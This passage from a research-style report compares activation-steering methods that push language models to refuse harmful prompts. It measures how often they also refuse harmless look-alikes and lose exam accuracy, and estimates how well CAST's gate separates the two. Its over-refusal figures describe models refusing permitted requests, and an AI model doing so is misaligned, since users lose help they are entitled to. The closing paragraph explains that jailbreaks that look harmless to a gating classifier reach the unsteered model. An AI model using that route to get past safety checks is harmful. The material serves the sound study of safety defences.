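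That advantage may partly reflect the test, because *PatchBench* fitted AdaSteer and AlphaSteer on harmful prompts from the same benchmark, though not on the test prompts themselves. Both methods could be less effective against new kinds of attack. The ranking also changed on Llama 4 Scout, where the gap was 1.9 with the vector always on and between 1.5 and 1.6 with the three other methods.

The results for general knowledge differ from those for the look-alikes. Averaged over the four smaller models, accuracy on MMLU fell by 1.3 points with CAST, 6.0 with AdaSteer and 7.0 with AlphaSteer, compared with 16.5 when the vector was always on. Exam questions look nothing like attacks, so CAST mostly leaves the vector off. AlphaSteer lost about 10 points on both Mistral and Gemma, which suggests that its added term was far from zero on some exam questions. Its harmless training prompts came from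 two sets of instructions, which may not fully cover exam questions.

### A gate is only as good as its signal

The published refusal rates allow a rough estimate of how often CAST's gate opens. Let q be the share of a group of prompts that it flags. If the vector works equally well on flagged and unflagged prompts, then

refusals with gate = refusals without vector + q × (refusals with vector always on − refusals without vector)

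In Lee and colleagues' test, this gives a q of about 82% for harmful prompts and 2% for ordinary instructions. In *PatchBench*, it gives about 70% for harmful prompts and 39% for harmless look-alikes. The two tests use different models and harmful prompts, but most of the rise from 2% to 39% surely comes from the look-alikes being harder than ordinary instructions.

*PatchBench* computed its condition vector by contrasting its harmful prompts with Alpaca instructions, and used look-alikes only to choose the layer and threshold. The vector may therefore represent features that look-alikes share with harmful requests, such as the topic of weapons. Adding look-alikes to the harmless side of the contrast might produce a better signal, but someone would have to write them for each kind of request.

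A stricter threshold for the gate would not solve the problem. If the gate's scores followed bell curves, opening on 70% of harmful prompts and 39% of look-alikes would imply that the two groups' average scores are only 0.8 standard deviations apart. A threshold that let the gate open on just 5% of look-alikes would then catch about 20% of harmful prompts. A gate with a poor signal therefore only moves the trade-off from the refusal threshold to the gate's threshold.

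A weak gate did little to reduce over-refusal on Llama 4 Scout. With CAST, Scout answered 94.6% of look-alikes, almost the same as the 94.5% it answered with the vector always on, but it refused only 44.6% of harmful prompts, down from 62.5%. The gate withheld the vector from many harmful prompts that needed it and from almost none of the look-alikes that the vector made Scout refuse. Scout refused fewer than 30 look-alikes, too few to estimate precisely how often the gate opened.

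The gate is also somewhat sensitive to how the look-alikes are worded. When the researchers replaced the test prompts with ones written by GPT-4o, the share of look-alikes answered with CAST fell by about 10 percentage points on both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma. The averages for AdaSteer and AlphaSteer changed by 2 points or less.

Stickland and colleagues tested a different kind of gate on Llama 2 7B Chat. Llama Guard 2, running as a separate model, classified every MT-Bench question as safe and about 70% of the jailbreak test prompts as unsafe. Steering only the flagged prompts at a multiplier of 0.5 raised the MT-Bench score from 6.05, with the vector always on, to the original model's 6.53. But jailbreak success was 20.0%, compared with 19.3% when the vector was always on and 20.3% without it, so most of an already small benefit disappeared. A probe on the model's own activations, which takes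 less compute, classified only 80% of the MT-Bench questions as safe.

A gate also gives attackers a new target. A jailbreak that looks harmless to the classifier reaches the unsteered model, so it doesn't have to overcome the push towards refusal as it would if the vector were always on. Stickland and colleagues leave the robustness of their classifiers against such attacks to future work, and *PatchBench*'s harmful variants were not designed to keep a gate closed.
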